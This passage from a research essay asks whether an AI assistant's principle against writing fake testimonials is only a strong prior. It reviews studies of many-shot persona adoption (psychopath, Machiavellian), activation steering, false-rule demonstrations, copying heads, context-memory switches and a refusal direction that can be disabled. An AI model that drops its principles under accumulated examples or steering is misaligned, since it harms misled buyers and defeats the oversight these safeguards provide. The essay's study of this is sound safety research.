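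Calling a principle "only a strong prior" means that the prior log-odds of violating it are a large negative number, and that contrary examples raise them. If the evidence from examples grows without limit, it eventually outweighs the prior, unless the prior probability of a violation is exactly zero.

### Personas and tipping points

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2026) tested an equation of this form using questionnaires about five personas that models rarely adopt by default: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist, and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each yes-or-no question asked whether the model would say a given statement. Before the question, the context contained up to 128 earlier questions with the answers the persona would give. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B,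 an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights.

They also varied a second influence, activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal state while it runs. To find a persona's vector, they recorded the internal state for answers that matched the persona and for answers that didn't, and took the difference between the two averages. They could add the vector at different strengths, or subtract it to push the model away from the persona.

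Their full equation for the log-odds of answering as the persona would is

$$\log\frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(c'\mid x)}=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the prior log-odds, $N$ is the number of examples, and $\gamma$ sets how much weight the examples get. The steering strength is $m$, and $a$ converts it into log-odds. The discount on later examples is $\alpha$. If it were zero, every example would count equally, as in the calculation about testimonials. Earlier research had found that each additional example adds less evidence, so Bigelow and colleagues let the evidence grow as $N$ raised to a power less than one. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in repeated games, where updates to Llama 3.1 70B's internal beliefs began at about the right size and later became too small.

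Steering appears in the equation as a change to the prior because it adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the context contains. Bigelow and colleagues derive this by assuming that a model represents a concept as a direction in its internal state, and that the concept's log-odds rise in proportion to how far the state lies along that direction. Moving the state a fixed distance in that direction then raises the log-odds by a fixed amount.

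For each persona, they fitted the four constants to 725 averages, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 numbers of examples. The probability of answering as the persona followed an S-shaped curve in $N^{1-\alpha}$. Steering towards the persona moved the curve to the left, so fewer examples were needed, and steering away moved it to the right. When they left some steering strengths out of the fit and predicted the probabilities at those strengths, the predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over the five personas. The test was made easier by the fact that the fit already included the same personas at nearby strengths, so most of the predictions were interpolations.

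Setting the log-odds to zero gives the tipping point, the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

$$N^*=\left(-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Predicted and observed tipping points correlated at 0.97. The equation worked about as well on two other models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and on Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples. It also worked on a task without personas, in which the examples swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news. The pattern did not hold under very strong steering, where the answers drifted towards an even split between yes and no regardless of how many examples the context contained.

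### Prior strength and sensitivity to examples

The tipping point depends on both the prior and the weight of the examples, so very different systems can have the same tipping point. It is therefore not a reliable measure of how firmly a model holds a principle.

In two hypothetical systems without steering, the evidence from contrary examples grows with the square root of their number, $N$. System A has prior log-odds of −12 and gives the examples a weight of 1, so its log-odds are $-12+\sqrt N$. System B has prior log-odds of −6 and a weight of 0.5, so its log-odds are $-6+0.5\sqrt N$. The table gives the probability that each system behaves contrary to its principle.

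| Contrary examples | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0006% | 0.25% |
| 36 | 0.25% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 12% | 27% |
| 144 | 50% | 50% |
| 196 | 88% | 73% |
| 256 | 98% | 88% |

A and B both reach even odds of violating the principle at 144 examples. At 36 examples, B is about nineteen times as likely as A to violate it, but beyond 144, A is more likely to. This is because A has a stronger prior and is more sensitive to examples. A steering vector that adds 3 to the log-odds of violation also distinguishes them, lowering the tipping point to 81 examples for A and 36 for B.

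Telling the systems apart requires measurements at several values of $N$. A test with no examples would measure the prior directly, but A would violate its principle in only about one conversation in 163,000, so a thousand test conversations would probably contain no violations. Bigelow and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from the model. That is much harder for a principle that an assistant could violate in many different ways of wording a reply.

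Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, used an equation with separate terms for the prior and for how efficiently a model learns from each example. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that instruction tuning had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but had not stopped the model from learning it from examples, so the behaviour returned when the context contained enough of them. It is fair to say that post-training gave this model only a strong prior against harmful behaviour.

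Sensitivity also differs between models when researchers measure it apart from the prior. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measured how far each model's log-odds on a hypothesis moved from their starting point as up to sixteen pieces of evidence accumulated. After all sixteen, the odds of the true outcome had risen by a factor of about 2.7 for Qwen3 without written reasoning, but only about 1.4 for Claude Opus 5. Low sensitivity was not an advantage here, because the evidence pointed towards the truth. Shapira and colleagues likewise found that Claude Opus 5 often failed to revise its answer in response to a credible source.

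A model's sensitivity may not be a single number. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that one head in two tosses of a coin and twenty heads in forty both suggest a 50% chance of heads. Someone who began with no idea of the coin's bias would raise that estimate to 60% after one more head in the first case, but only to 51% in the second. A belief therefore has both a current value and a weight, which is the number of new observations it is worth.

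They measured the weight by adding sixteen new tosses to a model's context and seeing how far its estimate moved. For an ideal observer, 64 earlier tosses are worth 64 observations, whether the context lists them one by one or only gives the totals. Across nine models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the list was worth between 20 and 53 observations and the totals between 9 and 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. So the same evidence can count for more or less depending on how it is presented, and a value of $\gamma$ from one kind of prompt may not apply to another.

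The result also depends on how a researcher measures the model's belief. In Llama-3.1-8B, a list of 64 tosses strongly affected which outcome the model wrote next, but a statement of the coin's bias hardly did. When the model instead estimated how many of the next hundred tosses would be heads, the statement had a large effect and the list had almost none. A rule stated in the context could similarly change what a model says about a kind of case without changing what it writes when such a case comes up.

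### Contrary examples that are not reasons

Both A and B give weight to contrary examples, which their priors must outweigh. A system could instead give them no weight, because having written fake testimonials before is not a reason for an assistant to write more. Suppose system C has prior log-odds of −6 and gives each example a weight of zero. With no examples, it violates its principle in 0.25% of cases, about 400 times as often as A. After 144 examples, A and B have reached 50%, while C is still at 0.25% and would stay there after any number of examples, even though its prior is much weaker than A's.

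To count as principled, C must also respond to facts that matter under the principle. An extra term can represent this:

$$L=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}+\delta r$$

where $r$ is 1 if the context gives good reason to think that nobody will be misled, and 0 otherwise. With $b=-6$, $\gamma=0$ and $\delta=10$, the system almost never writes invented testimonials for a live page, however many it has seen. If the shop owner explains that she needs them for a staff exercise in spotting fakes, the probability that it writes them rises to 98%. A stubborn system would have $\delta=0$ as well, and a mimic would have a large $\gamma$.

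The Bayesian account doesn't rule C out. An example adds evidence only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other, and that depends on what the hypotheses are about. Earlier replies full of invented testimonials are excellent evidence about the speaker's character, but they are nearly as likely whether or not the next page will mislead buyers, so they add almost no evidence on that question. Training on a corpus rewards attention to character, because a text with five fake testimonials will usually contain a sixth, even though the principle concerns the buyers.

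The persona experiments can't show whether any model resembles C, because Bigelow and colleagues deliberately chose behaviours that they expected models to adopt almost completely within 128 examples. The questions also ask what the model itself would say, and the earlier answers show which character it is supposed to be playing, so it is sensible for the model to give them weight.

*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more relevant test. It uses 3,500 prompts, each containing demonstrations of a false rule followed by a question about the real world. In one, a user claims that the force on a moving object is its mass times its final velocity, divided by the time taken, and gives three worked answers using this rule. The question is then what average force actually acts on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The right answer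 is 8 newtons, but the user's rule gives 24. The worked answers show what the user believes but give no reason to think that physics is different.

Most models followed the examples. Among answers that matched either the true rule or the false one, 55% of GPT-5.6 Sol's matched the true rule, compared with 14% to 45% for five other leading models. In Qwen3 base models, removing the worked answers raised this share by about 30 percentage points, while removing only the statement of the rule raised it by about 8. Larger Qwen3 models were better at learning from examples in general and slightly more likely to follow false ones.

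Some of these answers may come from misunderstanding the task. After a user explains a theory and works through three examples, a model might think the user wants a fourth and supply it, even if the model represents the correct physics. But the question asks for the actual force, so a system like C would have answered 8.

Li, Liu and colleagues then trained models on pairs of prompts in which the demonstrated rule applied in one and not in the other. The rate of true answers rose from 24% to 37% for Qwen3-14B and from 21% to 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, but hardly changed for Qwen3-4B. The trained models also became better at learning from examples that did apply. Developers can therefore make sensitivity to examples somewhat more selective without making a model ignore its context, although these models still followed the false rule more often than the true one. (Training can change priors as well,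 and some research suggests that internal directions control how far a model relies on its context.)

The coin experiments by Li, Wu and colleagues contain something closer to C. They instructed models to assume a particular probability of heads, in the strongest version "regardless of any observations". After sixteen new tosses, none of the six models with 8 to 32 billion weights revised its estimate of how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, but four of them revised their estimate of how likely the next toss was to be heads. An ideal observer would give equivalent answers to the two questions. A system that ignored the tosses because the instruction made them irrelevant would have ignored them for both. No model in these studies clearly behaves like C, though some do under particular conditions.

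### Behaving like a Bayesian

Even where the log-odds equation fits, the fit doesn't show that a model performs Bayesian inference. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the equation to averages over 100 randomly chosen sets of examples, and an average can hide what happens in each conversation. If the model gives the persona's answer a probability of 1% after half of the sets and 99% after the other half, the average is 50%, although no set produced a probability near 50%. A smooth curve could therefore come from sudden switches that happen at different points in different conversations.

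Most of the models were also small by current standards, and they answered yes or no without reasoning first. An assistant that discusses a marketing plan, asks what a text is for and then writes a page of it has many more options than the equation represents. Other equations can fit such data too. Arora and colleagues found that curves with no Bayesian basis described learning from examples about as well as their Bayesian ones, so they did not claim that language models are Bayesian learners.

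Some experiments test the Bayesian account more directly by checking for properties that any exact Bayesian predictor must have. Suppose such a predictor gives heads a probability of 60% and then generates imaginary tosses from its own predictions. Its estimate will rise after heads and fall after tails, but on average it must stay at 60%. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested this requirement, called the martingale property. The models met it over short sequences, but their predictions drifted over longer ones.

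The order of the examples gives another test. When coin tosses are independent, only the numbers of heads and tails should matter, but language models often change their predictions when the same examples are reordered. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian prediction and measure how much accuracy is lost. After 256 examples of a random sequence of zeros and ones, Qwen2.5-14B's slightly smoothed predictions were only 0.011 bits per symbol worse than exact Bayesian ones. (A fair coin toss carries one bit of information.) So a model can predict almost as well as a Bayesian even though the order of the examples affects its predictions. The equation may then be a useful summary of behaviour without describing the process that produces it.

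Models that reason in writing come much closer to the exact answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on twenty questions and on classifying invented proteins, with made-up classes, measurements and probabilities. The models generally violated Bayes' rule when they didn't reason in writing. When they did, modern models calculated the exact probabilities in the protein task, and when they could also run code, they closely approximated probabilities for which no exact formula was available.

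The coin experiments show something similar. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 earlier tosses then carried the weight of 58 to 67 observations in either form. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong total, which is good evidence that the written count helped produce the answer. These models were applying a general rule to the counts. A model whose yes-or-no answers fit a Bayesian curve may not be applying such a rule.

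### What the word "only" leaves out

A prior can favour a general way of deriving answers, as well as particular answers such as "no" to requests for fake reviews. Calling a principle "only" a prior overlooks the first possibility.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana et al., 2025) compares two such ways in small transformers. In one of its tasks, a network sees coloured balls drawn from an urn and must predict the next colour. A memorising predictor assumes the urn is one from its training. A generalising predictor allows for any mixture of colours. Both are Bayesian, and they differ only in their priors.

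Suppose training included just two urns, one 90% red and the other 10% red. A new urn then produces 12 red balls and 8 blue ones. The memorising predictor calculates that the 90% urn is 6,561 times as likely as the 10% urn to produce these draws, so it gives red a probability of about 90% for the next ball. The generalising predictor starts with one imaginary ball of each colour and adds the real ones, which gives 13/22, or 59%. This estimate is far more sensible, and it doesn't require the urn to have appeared in training.

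The trained networks behaved mainly like one predictor or the other. Training on a greater variety of urns moved them towards generalising, while training much longer on an intermediate variety moved them back towards memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues could predict these changes by treating training as assigning probabilities to whole strategies, based on each strategy's fit to the data and its complexity. On their account, a network's preference for the general method is a matter of probability, but the method still doesn't consist of a list of remembered urns.

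An assistant could likewise have a strong prior towards refusing certain requests, or towards working out whether buyers would be misled and answering accordingly. Only the second, a prior towards a general method, would give it both a verdict and a reason for it on a kind of request absent from its training.

The sceptic is right that enough contrary examples might still override a principle of this kind. That would be a serious weakness, but it would not show that the assistant had never considered the buyers.

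## Looking for a separate mechanism inside the model

If an assistant has a prior towards working out whether buyers would be misled, some process in the network has to do that. On the mechanism reading, researchers should be able to alter this process separately from whatever copies the context. They can test this by changing parts of a model while it runs, but they need a standard for calling two processes separate.

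Psychologists have long faced the same problem in studying brains. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient from the 1960s who, after a brain injury, read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school". He could still get the rough meaning of a written word, but he could no longer read its individual letters. One such patient doesn't show that people have two routes for reading, because reading letter by letter might just be harder, so that any damage would affect it first. The evidence for two routes is much stronger if other patients can sound out made-up words but no longer understand real ones. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of results a double dissociation.

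In a language model, the two abilities would be reasoning and copying, and each would have a component that researchers could disable without harming the other ability. The effects should also appear on tasks that weren't used to find the components, and preferably in other models. A network has so many components that a long enough search will find a few that happen to matter for one set of prompts.

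### Copying words, meanings and tasks

The clearest double dissociation so far involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Meta's Llama-2-7b has 1,024 of them. Some, called induction heads, copy text literally. Suppose a text contains the word "waxwing", split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". When "w" appears again, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and makes "ax" more likely to come next.

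Feucht and colleagues suspected that other heads copy whole words at once. They looked for these heads with activation patching, which involves running a model on two prompts, saving part of its internal state from one run, and inserting it into the other to see what changes. One prompt contained random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens and "w". The other prompt had a different first half, so nothing in it suggested "ax". The researchers took a head's output from just before the final "w" in the first prompt and inserted it at the same place in the second. If "ax" became more likely, the head's output already contained information about more than the next token.

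They then disabled the best word-copying heads, by fixing their outputs at average values, and tested Llama-2-7b on lists of ten words. The model got much worse at translating the words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. When they disabled the best token-copying heads instead, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. It could copy ordinary English words after either intervention, presumably because either kind of head can do it. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but the result for Pythia-6.9b was less clear. With 32 token-copying heads disabled, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent but more compact list comprehension instead of copying it exactly.

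So the standard can be met. But both kinds of head copy from the context, one literally and the other by meaning, and neither kind of copying requires reasoning about the content.

Function-vector heads come closer to carrying a rule. Their outputs represent the task that the examples in a context demonstrate, such as giving a word's opposite. Feucht and colleagues compared them with the word-copying heads in translation. One prompt translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, and another translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. When they moved the word-copying heads' outputs from the first prompt into the second, the model wrote the Chinese word for "child". When they moved the function-vector heads' outputs between prompts, the model kept the original word but changed the language. The model evidently represents the word and the task separately enough for researchers to change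 either alone.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled function-vector heads and literal copying heads in twelve models with up to 7 billion weights. In their main test, which gave a model ten examples of a task and then a new item, disabling function-vector heads sharply reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling copying heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads, as long as the researchers left on any heads that scored highly as both types. They also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of an ordinary text than the 50th. Disabling copying heads usually reduced this improvement more than disabling function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models.

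These two kinds of head may nevertheless have a common origin. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads started out as copying heads early in training and changed later, and they never saw the opposite. They speculate that copying helps a network learn the more abstract mechanism. Copying can't be essential, though. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes networks whose training loss left out every token that literal copying could have predicted. These networks copied far less than usual, yet they could still learn tasks from examples when the answer was not in the context.

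An abstract mechanism also isn't necessarily principled. If the shop owner's assistant has already written five batches of invented testimonials, those replies demonstrate a task too, roughly "write whatever marketing copy she asks for". A head that extracts this task and applies it to a new request does more than repeat words, but it is still continuing the pattern in the context.

### Switching between context and memory

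An assistant that resists its context has to get its answer from somewhere else, which for facts means the knowledge stored in its weights. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues looked for the part of a model that determines whether it answers from context or from stored knowledge.

The researchers gave models a false statement, such as "Paris is in England", followed by a question, "Where is Paris?", and an instruction to follow or ignore the statement. A model scored a point only if it answered "England" when told to follow the statement and "France" when told to ignore it. After fine-tuning on this task, versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 scored between 85% and 95%. The purpose of the fine-tuning was to get pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction, and a model that reliably answered them differently.

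In Llama-3.1-8B, activation patching between such pairs switched the answer even when it replaced only the last-token outputs of the attention heads in layers 12 to 16. But the answer given in the context didn't become likely until after layer 24. Minder and colleagues inferred that the earlier layers determine which source to use and later layers retrieve the answer.

They then asked how little of the state they could move. The internal state at layer 16 is a long list of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Let $h_t$ be the state in the run they want to change, $h_s$ the state in the other run, and $u$ a direction of length one. They replaced only the part of $h_t$ that lies along $u$:

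$$\tilde h_t = h_t-(u^{\top}h_t)\,u+(u^{\top}h_s)\,u$$

They adjusted $u$, with the model's weights frozen, until this replacement switched the answers as often as possible. Finally, they deleted the instruction from the prompts and set the position along $u$ by hand, at 6 for "follow the context" and −6 for "ignore it". The fine-tuned model scored 83% this way, compared with 95% with the written instruction.

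The same direction worked in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B that had never been trained on the task. That model scored 73% with the direction, far more than with the instruction alone. The base model scored zero with the direction and no examples, but with ten examples in the context, the direction worked better than it had in the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning had therefore not created the switch from scratch. Gemma and Mistral had similar directions of their own.

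Turning a switch by hand doesn't show that the model normally uses it. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) tested this with claims of different authority. Qwen2.5-7B followed confident claims, such as that the grass is "definitely purple", about 90% of the time. It followed the same kind of claim 14% of the time when the prompt called it an unverified rumour.

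As in the persona experiments, they found the direction for authority by taking a difference in means, subtracting the average state over low-authority prompts from the average over high-authority ones. They used only prompts whose claims were true, so that the direction couldn't simply encode which answer the model was about to give. Then they took pairs of prompts with the same false claim and swapped their states' positions along that direction, so every value they inserted had occurred naturally in the model.

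The exchange moved the answers by 68% of the gap in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. These figures add the effects of raising low authority and lowering high authority, so an exchange that fully swapped the answers would total 200%. Authority directions therefore account for some of authority's effect on the answers in an unaltered model, but by this measure most of it comes from elsewhere.

The directions also carried over poorly between tasks. A direction found on questions about colours scored 9% on questions about what objects are made of, compared with 57% for a direction found on the materials questions themselves. But when Shih and colleagues took the values from the colour questions and inserted them along the materials direction, the score was 68%. The model seems to represent authority as much the same kind of quantity in both tasks, but along different directions. In a further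 test on states and countries, a simple classifier could read the authority of a claim almost perfectly along a direction borrowed from the other task. Yet exchanging values along that direction at any one layer changed the answers by less than four percentage points, which suggests that a direction can carry information the model hardly uses at that layer.

The method of finding a direction matters too. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) examines how models keep track of what is true in different settings, such as inside a painting. In Qwen2.5-3B, a direction computed from averages worked no better than a random one, but a four-dimensional subspace found by training, as in the Paris experiment, gave full control of the answer and mostly carried over to other kinds of setting. So failing to find a common mechanism with averages is only weak evidence that none exists.

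None of this is a double dissociation. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) come closer in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*. They studied a part of the internal state, which they call the dark space, that has almost no direct effect on the next-token probabilities. At layers 20 to 23, they shuffled only this part among the tokens of a prompt. As a control, they shuffled a different part, chosen so that shuffling it would harm the prediction of ordinary text equally. The table shows how often each model preferred the right answer, meaning the false fact stated in the passage or, for the questions about cities, the truth.

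| Model and task | Unaltered | Dark part shuffled | Control part shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fact in a passage | 88% | 22% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B, stored fact about a city | 100% | 99% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fact in a passage | 83% | 65% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, stored fact about a city | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In Qwen, the two interventions have nearly opposite effects. In Llama, only half of this pattern appears, because the control harms neither ability. The tasks also differ in form, since the city questions are short and come with no passage.

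Some evidence counts against a single switch between context and memory. When Kuleshova and colleagues disrupted the dark part, the stored answer became more likely, but so did an unrelated wrong answer, by almost the same amount. The models were becoming less able to use the passage rather than turning to memory. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) likewise finds separate directions for context and stored knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B. These directions are almost exactly at right angles, and both are strongly active when the context is full of evidence. A single switch may be a good description only when the two sources conflict.

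### A direction for reasoning

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for the process of working out an answer, which is different from choosing a source. They collected questions that call for reasoning, such as school mathematics problems, and questions that call for recall, such as who wrote a certain book. GPT-4o scored each question in a large mixed benchmark from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (pure reasoning), and the researchers split the questions at 0.5.

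Their direction at each layer is again a difference in means, calculated at the last token of the question, before the model starts to answer:

$$r=\frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{x\in D_R}h(x)-\frac{1}{|D_M|}\sum_{x\in D_M}h(x)$$

Here $D_R$ is the set of reasoning questions and $D_M$ the set of recall questions. In Llama 3 8B, a question's position along $r$ had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's scores. Programming problems, which need both abilities, fell near the middle.

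Hong and colleagues then steered four base models by adding a multiple of $r$ to their states, which can also be described as shifting a prior. On the benchmark's reasoning questions, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 33.5% in Llama 3 8B, from 29.2% to 44.7% in Gemma 2 9B and from 11.3% to 16.5% in OLMo 2 7B, but only from 20.8% to 21.7% in Mistral 7B. Accuracy on school mathematics rose by 0.8 to 4.1 points. Steering in the opposite direction raised accuracy on the recall questions by 5.6 to 12.6 points.

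Another test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of 5,000 problems made by changing the numbers and other details in 100 familiar ones. Steering the models away from reasoning hurt performance more on the altered problems than on the originals. Slight steering in that direction even improved performance on the originals a little. One would expect this if the models had memorised some of the originals and had to work out the altered ones.

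These effects are real and run in opposite directions for reasoning and recall, but a single mechanism could produce both. The experiment finds a balance between two ways of answering without isolating a component for either. The researchers also chose which way to steer based on the type of question, and tuned the strength on similar questions. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving a base model information about the question type that it would otherwise have to infer from a bare prompt.

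Reasoning questions also differ from recall questions in vocabulary, length and subject, so a direction found by contrasting the two may represent one of those differences instead of reasoning. Hong and colleagues partly address this by showing that the same direction separates the two kinds of question in different subjects and languages. But a mathematics question is recognizable as mathematics in Chinese too, so the direction may still represent subject.

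*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method much more severely. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers often label a feature "reasoning" if it is more active on worked-out solutions than on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues took the 100 best candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each candidate, they inserted a few of the words that activate it most into ordinary web text. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates became noticeably more active.

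They used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to test 248 of the remaining features. Gemini tried to write passages that activated a feature without containing any reasoning, and to reword genuine reasoning so that the feature stopped activating. It succeeded often enough that none of the 248 passed as specific to reasoning. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

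There is a mathematical reason to expect this, because the autoencoder's training penalizes every feature it uses. Suppose that solutions always contain a cue like "wait", with strength 1 along a single direction. Suppose the reasoning also has total strength 1, but varies so much that it spreads evenly over 100 directions, with strength 0.1 along each. If the penalty removes anything below 0.2, the cue remains and all of the reasoning disappears, although both had the same total strength.

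Ma and colleagues rightly conclude that reasoning may be spread over many features or represented in a way that no single feature captures. They didn't test Hong's direction, which comes from averages and has no such penalty. But both methods select by contrast, so Hong's direction needs the same kind of test, with reasoning questions worded like trivia and trivia worded like reasoning questions.

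Nabi (2026) found in *Beyond Fixed Directions* that one direction in the internal state of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, separated 200 reasoning questions from 200 recall questions of similar length with 99.75% accuracy. But a classifier that saw only the words of the questions reached 96%, so the high accuracy is not evidence that the direction has much to do with reasoning.

Nabi also compared the model with a version further trained by reward on mathematics. A single direction still separated the questions almost perfectly, but that direction had changed. The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.45, equivalent to an angle of about 63 degrees. Nabi didn't intervene on the model while it ran, so the underlying computation may be the same but use a different direction. That would still be a problem for anyone hoping to find a principle's mechanism once and monitor it as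 training continues. The context switch transferred better. It worked across differently trained versions of Llama, though poorly in the fine-tuned base model.

### From facts and sums to principles

Setting the context switch in the shop owner's assistant to "ignore" at turn 12 would deprive the assistant of the facts it needs to apply its principle. With the switch set to "follow", the assistant could use those facts or go along with the owner's cheerful tone, so that setting allows both principled reasoning and context-mimicking. The authority experiments are slightly more relevant, because a claim's credibility is a reason to accept it, but they still concern only beliefs about grass.

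Reasoning ability has the opposite defect because it can serve any purpose. Suppose the owner has 50 reviews averaging 4.1 stars and wants an average of 4.5. The assistant can correctly work out that she needs 40 invented five-star reviews, since $(205+200)/90=4.5$. A direction that improved this arithmetic would also make the assistant more useful for committing fraud.

Minder and colleagues cite work by Andy Arditi and others that traced refusal in models to a single direction. But assistants refuse requests for poisons, private addresses and fake reviews, and a component common to all these refusals can't represent the particular consideration about buyers. Disabling it would change the verdict without revealing the reason for it.

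### The missing experiment

None of these studies applies the double dissociation standard to a normative principle. The closest precedent is the experiment on the model that had learned its scorers' supposed biases, where suppressing a few features also weakened a behaviour the model had never been trained to perform. A comparable experiment on the principle against misleading buyers would need several parts.

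The prompts should come in pairs that differ in one relevant fact, such as whether the testimonials will be published or used in a staff exercise. The word "fake" should appear in half of the harmless requests and half of the harmful ones. Researchers would then search for a component that reverses the model's verdict when its state is copied from one prompt to its partner. They should test that component, without further adjustment, on invented endorsements and on software that poses as happy customers. Directions for authority carried over badly from colours to materials, so researchers would be wise to search with several kinds of case from the start.

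Next, the researchers would disable the component and check what else changes. The model should still copy a paragraph accurately, match the owner's tone, refuse to help with poisons, and be able to say whether shoppers would believe the testimonials were real. If it can't do the last of these, the researchers have damaged its knowledge of the facts. If it can, but writes the testimonials anyway, they have found something that connects the fact to the verdict, which the model would need in order to decline for that reason.

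The reverse test would use a conversation in which the assistant has already written several batches of testimonials. Researchers would disable the attention heads that copy text and carry information about the demonstrated task. If the assistant then declines again, but still agrees when the text is for a staff exercise, copying had been overriding a process that was already present. If it declines every request, the intervention has only made it more likely to refuse in general.

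It is also hard to know what the component represents. Friedman and Duede point out that a classifier apparently trained to detect truth might instead have learned something that usually accompanies it, such as being widely believed by experts. They also describe a classifier that worked on affirmative sentences but failed on negated ones. A component for "misleads buyers" could turn out to represent "sounds like an advertisement". Testing it on sober text that misleads and gushing text that doesn't would help show which it represents.

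### If copying and reasoning share their parts

The experiment might find no double dissociation, because both kinds of answer could use mostly the same components, and they almost certainly share some. To apply its principle, the assistant has to carry "the page goes live on Friday" from an earlier message to the point where it forms a verdict. The attention heads that do this may also be the ones that copy a phrase to repeat. If so, disabling them would ruin both abilities.

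*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes attention heads that work like induction heads but operate on abstract variables instead of words. Suppose a context contains "dog, cup, dog" and "tree, key, tree", then "lamp, door". The next word should be "lamp", although no earlier sequence contained it, because the model continues the pattern of first item, second item, first item. The outputs of these heads closely resemble those of function-vector heads, so representing an abstract task may itself be a kind of copying that operates on abstract variables.

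Context-mimicking and principled reasoning could share parts of a model and still be different processes. For example, a program can multiply 347 by 28 by repeatedly adding 347. Breaking its adder would break both addition and multiplication, and it has no separate part that multiplies, but multiplying is still a different procedure from adding two numbers. The two procedures differ in what the program keeps track of while it uses the adder, such as how many additions remain.

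So requiring researchers to disable copying while leaving principled reasoning intact is probably too strict. It makes more sense to look for a representation of whether anyone will be misled and swap its value between prompts, as the translation experiments swapped the word and the language. If one such swap changed the verdicts on reviews, endorsements and forum software without affecting the assistant's tone or its ability to copy, the model would have a distinct process for the principle, even if every head involved also copied text. If each kind of request needed its own swap, tied to its own wording, the assistant would have a collection of habits, however well it behaved.

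## Robustness: changing with what matters and with nothing else

An assistant whose good conduct comes from a collection of habits fails the mechanism reading. It could still pass the robustness reading, which concerns only how its answers change. Researchers can test this without looking inside the model. They change one feature of a case, ask the question again, and compare the two answers.

### Two scores

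The stability score is the percentage of irrelevant changes to a case after which the model's verdict stays the same. The responsiveness score is the percentage of relevant changes after which the verdict changes and the model is right about both versions of the case.

Suppose researchers write 100 pairs of requests for invented reviews, and the two requests in each pair differ only in irrelevant features. In 70 pairs the shop owner sounds cheerful in one request and uneasy in the other, and in 30 the face cream has a different name. In another 100 pairs the purpose differs. One owner will publish the reviews as real, and the other needs them for a staff exercise in spotting fakes.

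A rigid refuser declines every request. An echoing system accepts cheerful requests and declines uneasy ones. In 80 of the pairs about purpose, the owner who means to deceive sounds uneasy and the one preparing the exercise sounds cheerful, so the echoing system gets both right without considering what the reviews are for. In the other 20, the two owners sound alike, so it gives them the same answer. A principled system occasionally misreads a request. The table gives invented scores for these three systems and for one that answers by tossing a coin.

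| System | Stability | Responsiveness | Responsiveness with the owner's tone held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid refuser | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Echoing system | 30% | 80% | 0% |
| Principled system | 96% | 91% | 91% |
| Coin tosser | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The rigid refuser scores highest on stability, and the echoing system scores nearly as high as the principled one on responsiveness. A fairer summary than either score alone is the lower of the two, which is 91% for the principled system and 30% for the echoing system. The right-hand column shows that the echoing system scored 80% on responsiveness because of a flaw in the test, which changed the tone along with the purpose.

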